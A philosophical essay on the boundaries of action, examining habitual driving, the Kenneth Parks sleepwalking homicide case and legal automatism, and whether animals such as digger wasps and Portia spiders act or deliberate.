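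Philosophers who think that reasons are causes have an answer. Peter Railton and Nomy Arpaly propose that the runner's goal does cause her movement, but unconsciously and without deliberation. Kalis and Ometto find two faults with this. It seems ad hoc to posit unconscious causes in exactly those cases where we would like to find reasons. And the proposal makes the problem of Davidson's climber harder to solve. Attempts to explain how reasons cause an action "in the right way" usually mention practical reasoning or the agent's awareness of his reasons, and these are the very things Railton says are absent from habitual action. (Defenders of unconscious causes do have other options, and Kalis and Ometto do not claim that the problem is insoluble.)

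They prefer Anscombe's account, on which a person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing and why, without having to observe herself. If a passenger asked the woman why she was indicating left, she would say she was turning at the church. If asked why she was turning there, she would say she was going home. She does not work this out from seeing her hand on the indicator, and she did not need to rehearse it beforehand. She knows it throughout the drive, much as she knows her own address while thinking about something else.

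On this account, the woman drives home intentionally and for a reason, even though her mind is on her manager. But not everything done from habit counts as intentional. Kalis and Ometto discuss Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba who, on landing, unthinkingly marched away in perfect formation. If the soldiers could not have said that they were marching in formation, or why, they were not doing so intentionally. The same would be true of the woman's slight lean into the bends.

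Her lack of memory afterwards is a possible difficulty, because if she cannot recall the left turn, it is unclear what shows that she knew she was making it. The account requires only that she could have answered at the time. This is plausible for the turn, since drivers interrupted by a passenger can normally say where they are going, but less plausible for each change of gear. Felletti argues that habitual actions are not intentional, because the agent's intentions do not cause them, but that they are still actions because the agent controls them. If she is right, a movement such as a gear change could be an act without passing Anscombe's test.

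### Braking for the child

The woman takes the usual road out of habit, but braking for the child is not a habit in the same sense, because she has never seen this child step off this kerb. She has braked for many other things, though, and no longer has to think about how.

Knowledge of facts might explain her competence. Jason Stanley argues that a habit is a settled belief about how to do something, so firm that the person never considers that it might be false. Miyahara and Robertson reply that such beliefs are too abstract. A driver may believe that staying two seconds behind the car in front is a way to stay safe, but that belief does not specify how hard to press the pedal.

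Hubert Dreyfus gave a different explanation, that experience changes how things look. People standing in a lift see one another as too close and step back without consulting a rule. Similarly, the woman sees the child as something to brake for. Miyahara and Robertson think this is partly right but makes the driver too passive. Good drivers also have a habit of glancing at the mirrors and the pavement before any danger catches their eye, which is why they see the child in time.

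Miyahara and Robertson turn to John Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), which defines a habit as a "special sensitiveness" to certain classes of stimuli, not the bare repetition of particular acts. They develop Dewey's view by arguing that habits produce intelligent behaviour by shaping perception, forming a network with one another, and working together with the surroundings. The driver's habit of scanning the pavement supports her habit of braking, and both rely on kerbs and road markings that make a child in the road stand out.

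The account explains well how she can brake sensibly without deliberating. Her braking is also an act by Anscombe's test, since if asked why she braked, she would say "There was a child." And unlike a knee jerk, her braking can be adjusted as she goes, for instance by easing off when the child jumps back.

But the Deweyan account does not support the capacity condition, because it does not require the driver to be able to deliberate. Miyahara and Robertson complain that if intelligence required the care and self-criticism that Ryle finds missing from habit, most animals would have none. A cat crossing a road also watches the traffic and stops for a car. If sensitivity and adjustment make the braking an act, the cat acts too. A defender of the capacity condition therefore has to point to something more in the woman's braking, such as her ability to recognise the child as a reason for braking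 and to say so.

### Driving past the chemist's

Slips like Thursday's are common. In a 1979 study by the psychologist James Reason, 35 volunteers kept diaries of their slips for two weeks and recorded 433, or about twelve each. Reason attributed 40 per cent to failures of storage, such as forgetting what one has already done or was about to do, and another 20 per cent to "test failures", in which a person does not check what she is doing at a crucial point and a more familiar sequence of actions may take over. One diarist went to get the car out, but stopped at the back porch and put on boots and a jacket for gardening. Missing the chemist's could belong in either group, depending on whether the woman forgot her errand or failed to bring it to mind in time. The diaries could include only slips that people noticed and wrote down, so the true number was presumably higher.

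Laboratory work suggests that old responses compete with new intentions, and that the time available affects which one wins. In a 2019 study by Robert Hardwick, Adrian Haith and colleagues, people spent several days practising pressing particular keys in response to symbols. The experimenters then swapped the keys for some of the symbols. Although participants knew the new rule, they often pressed the old key when they had to respond within about half a second, but pressed the right one when they had longer.

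Outside the laboratory, Mindy Ji and Wendy Wood found in 2007 that when people had strong habits, their past behaviour was a better predictor of what they did than their stated intentions were. Ji and Wood suggested that the intentions of such people might have no effect on what they do. Kalis and Ometto reply that whether someone acts for a reason depends on whether she can say, while she is acting, why she is doing it, and not on what she intended earlier. The runner with the injured knee can say that she is putting on her shoes to go running, so she is putting them on for a reason, even though she decided yesterday not to run.

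As she passed the chemist's, the woman could have said that she was driving home. Her driving was intentional under the description "driving home", but not under the description "driving past the chemist's", because she didn't realise she was doing that. Anscombe's poisoned water example has the same structure, with poison in place of the forgotten errand. *Explaining Actions With Habits* (Pollard, 2006) uses an example very similar to the woman's. When we say that someone missed a turning because she carried straight on "out of habit", we are explaining something she did.

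Still, this leaves out the more interesting half of the slip, that she failed to stop. She hadn't changed her mind about going to the chemist's, and she was annoyed with herself when she got home. She seems to have been intentionally doing one thing while still intending to do another that was incompatible with it. An account based only on what she could say at the time cannot explain why driving on was a *mistake*, since by that measure her drive on Thursday was just like Wednesday's. To explain the mistake, we also need the intention she formed at breakfast.

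Her failure to stop is an unwitting omission. *Habit, Omission and Responsibility* (2020) argues that habitual acts and unwitting omissions raise the same problem, because both cast doubt on the assumption that people are responsible only for what they are aware of. If her husband needed the medicine that night, he could fairly blame her for not stopping, even though she never thought, "I am driving past the chemist's."

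### Judging the habit

In *Habitual Agency*, David Owens (2017) locates the freedom of habitual action in the agent's attitude to the habit as a whole. He limits this claim to habits with three features. First, a person acquires the habit by repeatedly choosing to do something. Second, her habitual acts do not result from deliberating about their merits. Third, at least sometimes she chooses the act, and so does it intentionally.

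In one of Owens's examples, a man called Chris arrives at a beach where nearly everyone is naked and has to decide whether to undress. He thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. Chris has thought about what to do and made a choice, but he has not compared the arguments for and against, and he knows of nothing in favour of keeping his trunks on here. Owens thinks that Chris still acts intentionally. His act makes sense because of the habit it comes from, provided that he does not judge the habit worthless.

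Owens contrasts habits with policies. If the woman had decided to take the church road every day because it was quicker, and then learned that it was slower, keeping to it simply as a matter of policy would make no sense. A habit need not rest on a standing reason like this. In Owens's example, someone goes for a walk on Monday for the exercise, on Tuesday to avoid work and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday he has a habit of walking, and he can walk from habit even if none of those reasons applies.

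On this view, a person acting from habit cannot settle what she does by judging whether *this act* is a good idea, since she would then no longer be acting from habit. She is free because she can settle whether she acts from habit at all, by judging whether the habit is good. Owens requires her to judge whether the habit is valuable for its own sake, as when a truthful woman values truthfulness even where a lie would do more good.

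This last requirement makes his account fit Chris better than it fits the driver. Turning left at the church is valuable only because it gets her home, and Owens says that a habit with only this kind of value can't make sense of an act that the agent knows will bring no benefit. But the driver doesn't need his defence. On most evenings turning left does get her home, and on Thursday she doesn't know that she is making a mistake.

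### Three possible links with deliberation

The accounts above suggest three relations that might satisfy the connection condition for habitual acts: the habit began in choice, the agent can intervene as she acts, or she can set out to change the habit. Two more cases help to test them. The woman says "Off we go" whenever she starts the engine, a phrase she picked up from her father without noticing. Whenever her neighbour drives over a bump, he compulsively goes back to check that he hasn't hit someone.

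A habitual action need not originate in a choice to count as something a person does. The woman never chose to start saying "Off we go", but saying it is clearly something she does. Pollard mentions that people acquire some habits unintentionally, and Owens allows that habits can spread by imitation, though he concentrates on those that people form by choice. Requiring an origin in choice also fails to separate habit from compulsion, because the neighbour may have had good reason to go back the first time. On both Wednesday and Thursday, the woman was following a road she had once chosen, but we can learn little from a choice she made six years ago about how she was connected with her driving as she passed the chemist's.

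The power to step in at the time is a better criterion. If her baby is asleep in the back, the woman can stop herself from saying "Off we go". On Thursday she also had the power to stop, since she would have pulled over if a passenger had said "Chemist!", but nothing prompted her to use it. A word would have been enough to stop her, though it could not have stopped a seizure. This counts against the objection, which could also be made about the angry man, that deliberation was not really "open to her" at that moment. Miyahara and Robertson also cite evidence that people can suppress a habitual response by watching for it as the cue appears.

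The compulsion is a harder case for the proposal. The neighbour may tell himself that it was only a pothole and still be unable to drive on. If he cannot refrain, the proposal seems to imply that going back is not an act. But he indicates, waits for a gap in the traffic and turns the car round in order to check the road, and it would be strange to say that this merely happens to him. Perhaps he can step in to some extent, since he could delay the turn to let an ambulance pass. In that case the power to step in comes in degrees, and an act requires only some of it. Alternatively, we could say that he acts but is not free not to, but we would then have to give up the claim that an agent could have withheld any act he performs.

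Behaviour does not count as an act just because the person can set out to change it. The woman can train herself out of her father's phrase, or tape a note to the steering wheel before her next errand, and the neighbour can get treatment, but people can also set out to cure their snoring, which is not an act. Owens says he might stop biting his nails if he learned that it disgusted someone, but this would not show that he bites them intentionally. The ability to change habits does explain why people are answerable for them over time. The husband who complains about the medicine may add that she always forgets things on that road and should have left herself a note. This ability also recalls Müller's suggestion that only a being that reasons can work on its own character.

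Together, the second and third links give a reasonable account of *habit* in the strict sense: an acquired readiness to act in a certain way that its owner can follow, withhold or set out to change. (Experimental psychologists also use the word for something different, a learned response that persists when its outcome has lost its value or no longer depends on the response.) But withholding a habitual act may not require the ability to deliberate. A carthorse that has walked the same round for years will stop for a fallen branch. Douskos reports that the control Pollard has in mind is *rational* control, and a defender of the capacity condition has to rely on the word "rational". The woman does not start to deliberate either when the passenger says "Chemist!", but she remembers a decision she made that morning and pulls over because of it. The horse stops because of the branch, and that is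 a real difference between them unless the horse too can make decisions and be reminded of them.

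## The sleepwalking driver: movements that are not acts

The woman who drove past the chemist's was awake, and a word from a passenger would have stopped her. In the early hours of 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old from the Toronto area, also drove a route he knew, but as far as anyone could establish he was asleep. He drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people.

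The Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *R. v. Parks* (1992) describes a man who had lost money betting on horses, stolen some $30,000 from his employer and lost his job. He had no quarrel with his victims, his parents-in-law, who knew about his troubles and supported him. He was due at their house for supper that same day to discuss them. Several of his relatives had a history of sleepwalking or similar problems.

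Broughton, Billings and colleagues (1994), in *Homicidal Somnambulism*, give a fuller account of the night. They include doctors who testified for Parks and two of his lawyers, so they are not neutral. Parks had not slept on the Friday night. He played rugby on Saturday and fell asleep on the couch at about half past one on Sunday morning. His next memory was of his mother-in-law's frightened face. In between, he put on his shoes and jacket, went out without locking the door, which was unlike him, and drove a route with up to three traffic lights. Edwardh (2004), in *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism*, notes that most of the journey was by superhighway, which probably made it easier. Parks had severed tendons in both hands, but felt no pain until he had been at the police station for several minutes.

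### The evidence and the verdict

Five doctors testified for the defence that Parks had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution called no expert to contradict them. When counsel asked whether someone could form a plan while awake and ensure that they carried it out asleep, the answer was "absolutely not". The court also heard that Parks could not have intended, understood or stopped what he was doing. Frank Ervin, a neurologist and psychiatrist, explained that in deep sleep the cortex, which controls thought and voluntary movement, is "effectively in coma". Older structures deep in the brain keep working, and these are enough for moving about and responding to things more or less by reflex.

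Lawyers call this condition *automatism* and describe it as a defence, but it differs from an excuse. A crime normally consists of prohibited conduct (the *actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind, and Canadian law treats voluntariness as part of the conduct. Parks was therefore claiming that there had been no voluntary act to excuse. Once the accused produces some evidence of automatism, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, the judge acquitted him of attempted murder, and two higher courts upheld the result. The jury could have acquitted him simply because it was unsure, but the Supreme Court judges accepted the evidence that Parks had been asleep.

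They also had to decide which kind of automatism this was. If the condition came from a "disease of the mind", the right verdict was insanity, which at that time meant indefinite detention in hospital. Otherwise Parks would go free. Earlier judges had asked whether the cause was internal to the person or external, like a blow to the head, and whether the danger was likely to recur. Justice La Forest thought the first question unhelpful here, because ordinary stress might affect a sleeper much as a concussion affects someone who is awake. The experts put the risk of another violent episode at almost nil.

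The English Court of Appeal had reached a different result a year earlier, in *R. v. Burgess*. Burgess and a friend fell asleep watching a video, and she woke to find him hitting her over the head with the video recorder. A doctor called his condition pathological and said it could recur. The court upheld a verdict of insanity, but it did not hold that Burgess had acted voluntarily. The two courts disagreed about whether a violent sleepwalker is ill and what should happen to him.

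### A sleeping deliberator

Parks satisfied the capacity condition. Four days before the killing he had gone to his first meeting of Gamblers Anonymous, and on the Saturday he had decided to put off a difficult talk with his grandmother and play rugby instead. His movements that night were far more complex than a sneeze and seemed directed at ends, such as getting to a particular house. If they were not acts, then someone able to deliberate can make a long, organised series of movements without acting. *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking* (Grant and Spitz, 1993) quotes an earlier Canadian definition of automatism that allows for this, describing a person who, "though capable of action", is not conscious of what he is doing.

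The case does not refute the capacity condition, but it shows that meeting the condition is not sufficient to make a movement an act.

A defender might object that Parks could not deliberate because he was asleep. As with the angry man, this depends on whether we mean a general ability or one that the person can use at that moment. Parks kept the general ability, just as a pianist keeps the ability to play while asleep. He lacked the ability he could use at that moment, so the narrower reading excludes him without any further requirement. But a man who sneezes while deliberating has even that ability, and the man who smashed the plate may not. Aristotle compares people overcome by anger or appetite with people who are asleep, mad or drunk, because all of them have knowledge in one sense and lack it in another. He still thinks that the angry man acts voluntarily.

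On either reading, then, we still need something like the connection condition.

### "Either conscious or habitual"

American law has a well-known formula for the difference between the two drivers. In 1962 the American Law Institute adopted the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute for state legislatures to draw on. The foreword to the 1985 edition lists thirty-four new state codes that the Code had influenced to some extent.

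Under section 2.01 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person is guilty of an offence only if the conduct includes a voluntary act, or the omission of an act that the person was physically able to perform. Reflexes, convulsions, movements during unconsciousness or sleep, and conduct under hypnosis do not count as voluntary. Nor does any other movement that is not a product of the actor's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual".

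Because of the last two words, the habitual driver's movements still count as acts. When the woman turns left at the church while thinking about her manager, the turn is a product of her habitual effort or determination. The section explicitly excludes the sleepwalker, and the word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters thought movements in sleep do not come from the actor's effort or determination at all.

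It is less clear why they do not. Parks must have exerted himself a good deal, so "effort" has to mean effort that *he* made, not just exertion that went on in his body, and this is the distinction we were trying to explain. The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 0702 0201* also treats effort and determination as the chief mark of a voluntary act without explaining what makes them the defendant's own.

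New York uses a different test. The New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of terms* defines a voluntary act as a bodily movement "performed consciously as a result of effort or determination", and does not mention habit. On a strict reading, this could exclude some of the woman's gear changes. A prosecutor would presumably answer that she was conscious throughout the drive, even if she was not thinking about the gears. That seems right, but it makes being conscious of a movement a much weaker requirement than paying attention to it.

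### What sleepwalkers experience

Consciousness is still the most obvious difference between the drivers. Memory can't be the difference, since the woman remembers nothing of her journey either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleepwalking Man Acquitted Again*, the judge who cleared Parks of attempted murder said the prosecution had to prove he was conscious at the time.

Sleep research makes this answer less secure. *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* traces reports of dream-like experience during sleepwalking back to the eighteenth century. In the 1960s, the first recordings of sleepwalkers' brain activity showed that sleepwalking starts in slow-wave sleep. Researchers thought this stage was almost dreamless, so they largely dismissed the reports.

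Patients often report otherwise. *Clinical Features and Pathophysiology of Disorders of Arousal in Adults* covers people who partly wake from deep sleep, as sleepwalkers do. Thirty-five of them (77 per cent) could at least sometimes recall something that had gone through their minds. For 64 per cent of the whole group, this included something frightening, such as a pursuer or a falling ceiling, and some had jumped out of bed, run or kicked because of it. *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, a laboratory study, recorded 79 episodes in 20 patients, who reported an experience after 56 per cent of the sleep-talking episodes.

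Other evidence suggests that sleepwalkers may experience nothing. *Sexsomnia*, a review of research on sexual behaviour during sleep, concludes that awareness and control are typically absent, and notes that many patients describe their episodes as "blank". Parks himself rarely remembered dreams, and when researchers woke him twice from deep sleep he reported nothing. The evidence on both sides is inconclusive, because people can forget experiences or invent them on waking, and talking in one's sleep is very different from driving. But it is no longer safe to assume that sleepwalkers in general experience nothing.

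This is not much of a problem for the *Model Penal Code*, which excludes movements during sleep whether or not the sleeper is dreaming, but it makes the philosophical question harder. A man who leaps out of bed because he dreams that the ceiling is coming down seems to have a reason for leaping. Grant and Spitz mention a mother who killed her nineteen-year-old daughter on waking from a nightmare in which North Korean troops were attacking the girl. The court acquitted her on the ground that the killing was not her act. But if she was trying to fight off the soldiers, she arguably did act, though under a mistake, as the man at the pump does when he unknowingly poisons the household.

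One difference is that the man at the pump could discover his mistake. If someone shouted that the water was poisoned, he could stop pumping for that reason. A dreamer may be unable to check what she seems to see against anything in the room. Her movements would then fit the dream, but she could not correct them in response to the things that would matter to her if she were awake.

### Reasons and the power to stop

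Grant and Spitz complain that the judges never asked what directed the drive, if Parks's mind did not. He did not attack people at random, after all. Broughton and colleagues suggest that the next day's visit was on his mind as he fell asleep. They also suspect that his parents-in-law found him wandering about the house and that he became violent when someone got in his way, but they admit they have no evidence either way.

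Even if they are right about the visit, a movement with a destination isn't necessarily an act. Ervin's testimony gives a rough account of how a sleeping brain might steer a body along a practised route. Animals have the same deep structures, but an animal that is awake is also using the rest of its brain, so the shared structures don't show that animals merely behave.

Parks must have responded to some features of the road, or he would have crashed. But he did not respond to his affection for his mother-in-law, to the look on her face before he woke, or to the injuries to his own hands. Broughton and colleagues describe another, starker case, in which a 50-year-old man with a history of sleepwalking pulled off a highway to sleep and about an hour later drove off along the wrong side of the road. Oncoming drivers saw his blank expression and sounded their horns, but he kept going until he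 hit a car head-on, and three people died. By contrast, the woman on her way home braked for the child even though she was hardly attending to the road.

The sleepwalker and the woman also differ in how they can be stopped. Broughton and colleagues write that a sleepwalker's behaviour seems "preprogrammed" and has to run its course, and that other people cannot usually deflect it. They can sometimes end it, however. About half the patients in the study of disorders of arousal could wake during an episode, for example when someone shouted, though not every time. A word may therefore stop a sleepwalker, just as her passenger's "Chemist!" stops the woman. But the shout stops the sleepwalker by waking him, as it might stop a man from snoring, whereas the passenger reminds the woman of a reason to pull over, and she pulls over for that reason.

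This suggests that responsiveness to reasons is the most important of the three. The power to stop matters when it is a power to stop *for a reason*. Consciousness matters because someone who has no idea what he is doing cannot see anything as a reason for or against it. The neighbour with the compulsion may be unable to give up his check, but he knows what he is doing and can put it off for a good reason.

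It also fits the rest of Parks's night. His memory was patchy after he saw his mother-in-law's face. He recalled calling "kids, kids" to reassure the children upstairs, although they reported hearing only animal noises. He also recalled finding the knife in his hands as he sat in the car, shaking it onto the floor, and going to the police for help. The drive to the police station therefore looks like something he did, if only just, whereas the drive to the house does not, even though he had the same general ability to deliberate on both drives. There may have been no exact moment at which he began to act.

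### Blame and the nature of action

Lawyers may not be trying to describe action, since they need to decide whom it is fair to punish. *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?* begins its account of the voluntary-act rule from the thought that conduct is what justifies punishing us. H2O's *The Voluntary Act*, a chapter of a legal casebook, says it would be unjust to punish someone for an act done while sleeping, but still calls it an act. Perhaps judges simply call a movement "involuntary" once they have decided not to blame anyone for it. Philosophers can draw the line elsewhere. McGinn, in *Action, Reaction, and Reflex*, counts even reflexes as a type of action because they serve a purpose, as a blink protects the eye.

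The structure of the law gives some reason to doubt this. Justice La Forest openly relied on policy, including the protection of the public and the risk that defendants would fake sleepwalking, but he did so when choosing between an acquittal and a verdict of insanity. He treated the need for a voluntary act as a separate matter. Courts can also acquit people without denying that they acted voluntarily, as when someone kills in self-defence.

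Conversely, people can be blamed even when they were in a state of automatism. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sullivan* concerned two men who became violent after voluntarily taking drugs, and who argued that the drugs had left them in a state of automatism. The court confirmed Sullivan's acquittals, although many people would blame a man for getting into such a state. McGinn uses "action" more widely, but he still separates reflexes from reactions such as slamming on the brakes, partly because people can train themselves not to react. This distinction is close to the one the lawyers need.

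The reply shows that judges apply an idea of voluntary action that is not just a verdict about blame, but not that they apply it accurately. A jury has to decide, yes or no, whether a man who may have been half awake acted voluntarily, and the *Model Penal Code* classes a sleeper who flees an imagined fire with one whose leg twitches.

No one can be certain about Parks either. Broughton and colleagues were sceptical at first and tried without success to lead him into inconsistencies, but they concede that formal proof is impossible in such a case. The argument against treating the capacity to deliberate as sufficient does not depend on whether the verdict was right. A sleepwalker who goes down to the kitchen and moves the chairs about, without committing a crime or doing anything blameworthy, would support it equally well.

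## The spider and the digger wasp: whether animals act

A spider crossing the floor may be acting even though it has never been able to deliberate, whereas Kenneth Parks was able to deliberate but was probably not acting when he drove to the house. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt compares such a spider with one whose legs make the same movements because a child is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is walking, and Frankfurt thinks that a person who raises his arm differs in the same way from a person whose arm someone else lifts.

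### Guidance

The first spider has what Frankfurt calls *guidance*: the creature itself controls the movement as it happens. Frankfurt distrusted theories like Davidson's, which identify an action by what caused it. He argued that any such causes might also produce a movement that plainly isn't an action, as when the climber's desire and belief loosen his grip. He looked instead at what happens during the movement. A creature can guide a movement without interfering with it. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and leave the controls alone, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready and able to step in.

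Some movements serve a purpose even though the creature does not guide them. For example, a man's pupils widen in the dark and keep adjusting as the light changes, but a mechanism inside him controls them rather than the man himself.

Frankfurt concluded that an account of action cannot rest on "concepts which are inapplicable to spiders", as quoted in the lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*. Butterfill sets out the reasoning in another lecture, *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*. Spiders do some things, while other things merely happen to them, and the contrast is the same in people. But spiders neither have intentions nor deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in people either. Replacing "intention" with "the ability to deliberate" turns this into an argument against the capacity condition.

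The weak point in Frankfurt's argument is the claim that the two contrasts are the same. A pot plant that turns towards the window also differs from one that somebody turns by hand, but few people would say that the first plant acts. Frankfurt could reply that a mechanism in the stem turns the plant, whereas the spider itself moves its legs. But this assumes that we can tell a spider apart from the mechanisms inside it. Parks, for example, steered along a road, but the medical evidence suggested that older structures in his brain did the steering. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, uses empirical psychology to try to work out what guidance by an individual consists in. Without such an account, Frankfurt's argument shows that a walking spider plays a part in its own movements that a puppet does not, but it doesn't show that human action involves nothing more.

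### The power to do it or not

Helen Steward argues that a movement is the animal's own when the animal settles whether it happens. Her article *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, starts from a distinction made by the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. Copper sulphate has a *one-way power* to dissolve in water, because under the right conditions it must dissolve. A *two-way power* is the power either to do something or to refrain. A woman who can raise her arm now could also, in exactly the same situation, leave it where it is. Steward counts only things with two-way powers as agents. She thinks we can describe rusting either as water acting on iron or as iron acting on water because neither could have done otherwise.

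She believes that many animals have two-way powers. Instinct gives an animal its goals but often leaves it to settle where, when and how to pursue them. A dog can urinate now or run after a stick first. A spider has much less freedom, though it may be able to choose between two places for its web. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, contrasts a cow wandering across a field with a paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims with tiny hairs. If the temperature and acidity of the water fix how the paramecium moves, nothing is left for it to settle. The cow cannot decide to give up grazing, but it need not have taken exactly those steps at that moment.

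Aquinas also thought that a being with mastery over its actions can pursue a thing or not, but he traced this mastery to the ability to deliberate. Steward in effect separates this mastery from deliberation. If she is right, animals have the power that made deliberation seem so important to action, even though they cannot deliberate.

Her view requires that the cow could have moved differently even if everything before the movement had been exactly the same, and that the movement was still not a matter of chance. We could not establish this by watching cows, because exactly the same circumstances never occur twice. The weaker claim that the cow would have gone another way if it had seen or wanted something else would not separate the cow from the paramecium, because the paramecium would also have swum differently in warmer water.

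Steward (2009) denied in an earlier paper, *Animal Agency*, that what counts as an agent is only a matter of choosing a definition. She appealed to evidence that infants acquire a basic concept of an agent before they have a full concept of belief. Psychologists study this with experiments such as one Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the same toy, which suggests they had expected it to keep pursuing the same toy. The difference in looking time disappeared when a rod replaced the hand.

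Steward argues that adults, too, can understand what an agent is without thinking about beliefs. This matters because philosophers have often doubted that animals have beliefs. Stephen Stich asked how we could say that a dog believes there is a cat up the tree if we don't know whether the dog distinguishes cats from squirrels. If Steward is right, we can say that the dog is chasing something without answering Stich's question.

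### The wasp at her burrow

The best-known evidence on the other side is a story about a digger wasp, made famous by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett. Both took it from the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Dennett used Wooldridge's *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), and Hofstadter used a later book of his that tells the story in nearly the same words. A female wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check that all is well, comes out and pulls the cricket in. But if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. Wooldridge reported that this happened forty times on one occasion.

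Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used it to describe a fear about free will, that we might be like the wasp, only less obviously. If the story is true of wasps in general, it is also a problem for Steward, since the wasp seems unable to do anything except check.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre found the same persistence in every wasp he tested in that colony. But in a colony some distance away, the first wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three trials and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours eventually did the same. In a third place, the wasps again kept checking. Fabre believed instinct was fixed, and he treated the wasps that changed their behaviour as exceptions.

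The contrary evidence disappeared as writers retold the story. Wooldridge's probable source was a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which described Fabre's result and, in the same paragraph, a different one reported by the American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham. The Peckhams' wasp pulled her grasshopper straight in after they had moved it four times on one day, four times on the next and seven times on the last. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

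In 1985 Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test that Keijzer found. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps went back inside to check all fifteen times, and ten broke the pattern by taking the prey in. Another five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

Going back in may also have a practical purpose. Walter Teschner noticed in the 1950s that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round, so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought repeating the visit was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the burrow.

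Keijzer corrected the claim that wasps always repeat themselves, but twelve of Brockmann's 31 wasps did so to the end. Stopping after a few trials doesn't prove that a wasp has a two-way power either, since a response may fade with repetition even in very simple animals. But even the wasp that checked forty times had to find the cricket, seize it and haul it back to the right spot, and she seems to have guided these movements in Frankfurt's sense. The man who keeps driving back to check that he hasn't hit anyone is also stuck in a loop, and he acts each time. The wasp's repetition is therefore better evidence of how little she takes into account than of whether she acts.

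Keijzer suggests that the story persuades people because the experimenter seems to have complete control over the wasp, which may be enough to stop us from seeing her as an agent. He cites a 2003 study in which moving objects on a display no longer seemed alive to people who could start the display themselves. If he is right, we should be cautious about our first impressions, both of agency and of its absence. This also limits what Steward can infer from infants, because an early and natural concept of an agent might still lead people to misclassify particular creatures.

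Other research has found that insects can behave more flexibly. In the 1930s, Gerard Baerends and his wife marked individual digger wasps and gave them plaster nests whose contents they could change. They found that a wasp with several nests inspects each one, adjusts how much food she brings to what she finds there, and can remember what she found until the next day. In 2023, Jeremy Field and his colleagues reported that wasps of the same genus could keep track of up to nine nests and usually fed their young in order of age.

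Bumblebees can also improve on what they see others do. In a 2017 study by Olli Loukola and colleagues, bees watched another bee roll the farthest of three balls to a target for sugar water. When tested themselves, they usually rolled the nearest ball instead, even when it was a different colour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that insects only run through fixed sequences, although flexible behaviour need not involve deliberation.

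### Spiders that plan a route

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* are harder to reconcile with the view that small animals cannot deliberate. They hunt other spiders and often reach them by a roundabout route. Steward describes one in an Australian rainforest that could not lure a spider from the centre of its web. The *Portia* went out of sight for about an hour, reappeared on a rock above the web and swung in on a thread to eat its prey.

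A single observation could be luck, but *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes* (Tarsitano and Jackson, 1997) reports tests on 624 hungry, laboratory-raised *Portia* that had never faced a detour. From a platform, each *Portia* could see a dead spider hanging at the end of one of two raised routes. To reach it, the *Portia* had to climb down, lose sight of the prey and find the pole where the correct route began. Sometimes this meant heading away from the prey or walking past the wrong pole. The experiment used six layouts, with the prey at the end of either route.

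In five of the six layouts, the spiders that went to a pole favoured the correct one by a statistically significant margin. In the sixth, too few chose a pole to give a firm result. Many spiders went to neither pole. Spiders that took the wrong route gave up more often than those that took the correct one, usually at the top of the first pole, although spiders on either route could not see the prey from there.

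In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested fifteen spider species, including several kinds of *Portia*, on a tower surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. All fifteen species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reports 251 correct choices and 15 wrong ones from this work, and adds that the experimenters removed the prey once the spider had left the tower.

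Three years later, Cross and Jackson, in *Portia’s capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, tested whether the spiders take a detour only when they need one. When there was no direct path to the prey, 38 of 60 spiders chose the long walkway. When a causeway led straight there, 49 of 60 headed for the causeway. None of the 49 spiders that saw bits of dead leaf instead of prey took the long walkway. (The experimenters counted a trial only if the spider had spent at least four minutes looking at the important parts of the scene, so the figures describe spiders that had inspected the routes.)

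Aristotle describes deliberation as working back from an end to a first step, and *Portia* comes close to doing this. The spider's end is to eat its prey, and the first step is to go to the right pole. But we don't know how it finds that step. Perhaps its gaze just follows the walkway back from the prey, and it then goes wherever the walkway ends. Tarsitano and Jackson looked for a simple rule relating the type of route to the spiders' choices, found none, and recommended studying how the spiders scan the scene.

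There is less evidence that *Portia* weighs considerations for and against a route. One species usually approaches spitting spiders from behind, out of their line of fire. But a female carrying eggs in her mouth has to release them before she can spit, and the *Portia* often takes the shorter route to her from the front, as though it were weighing danger against distance. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* rejects this as evidence of planning, and natural selection could have produced a separate response to each kind of prey. Cross and colleagues also think that the spiders' abilities are innate, but they point out that an innate ability can be flexible.

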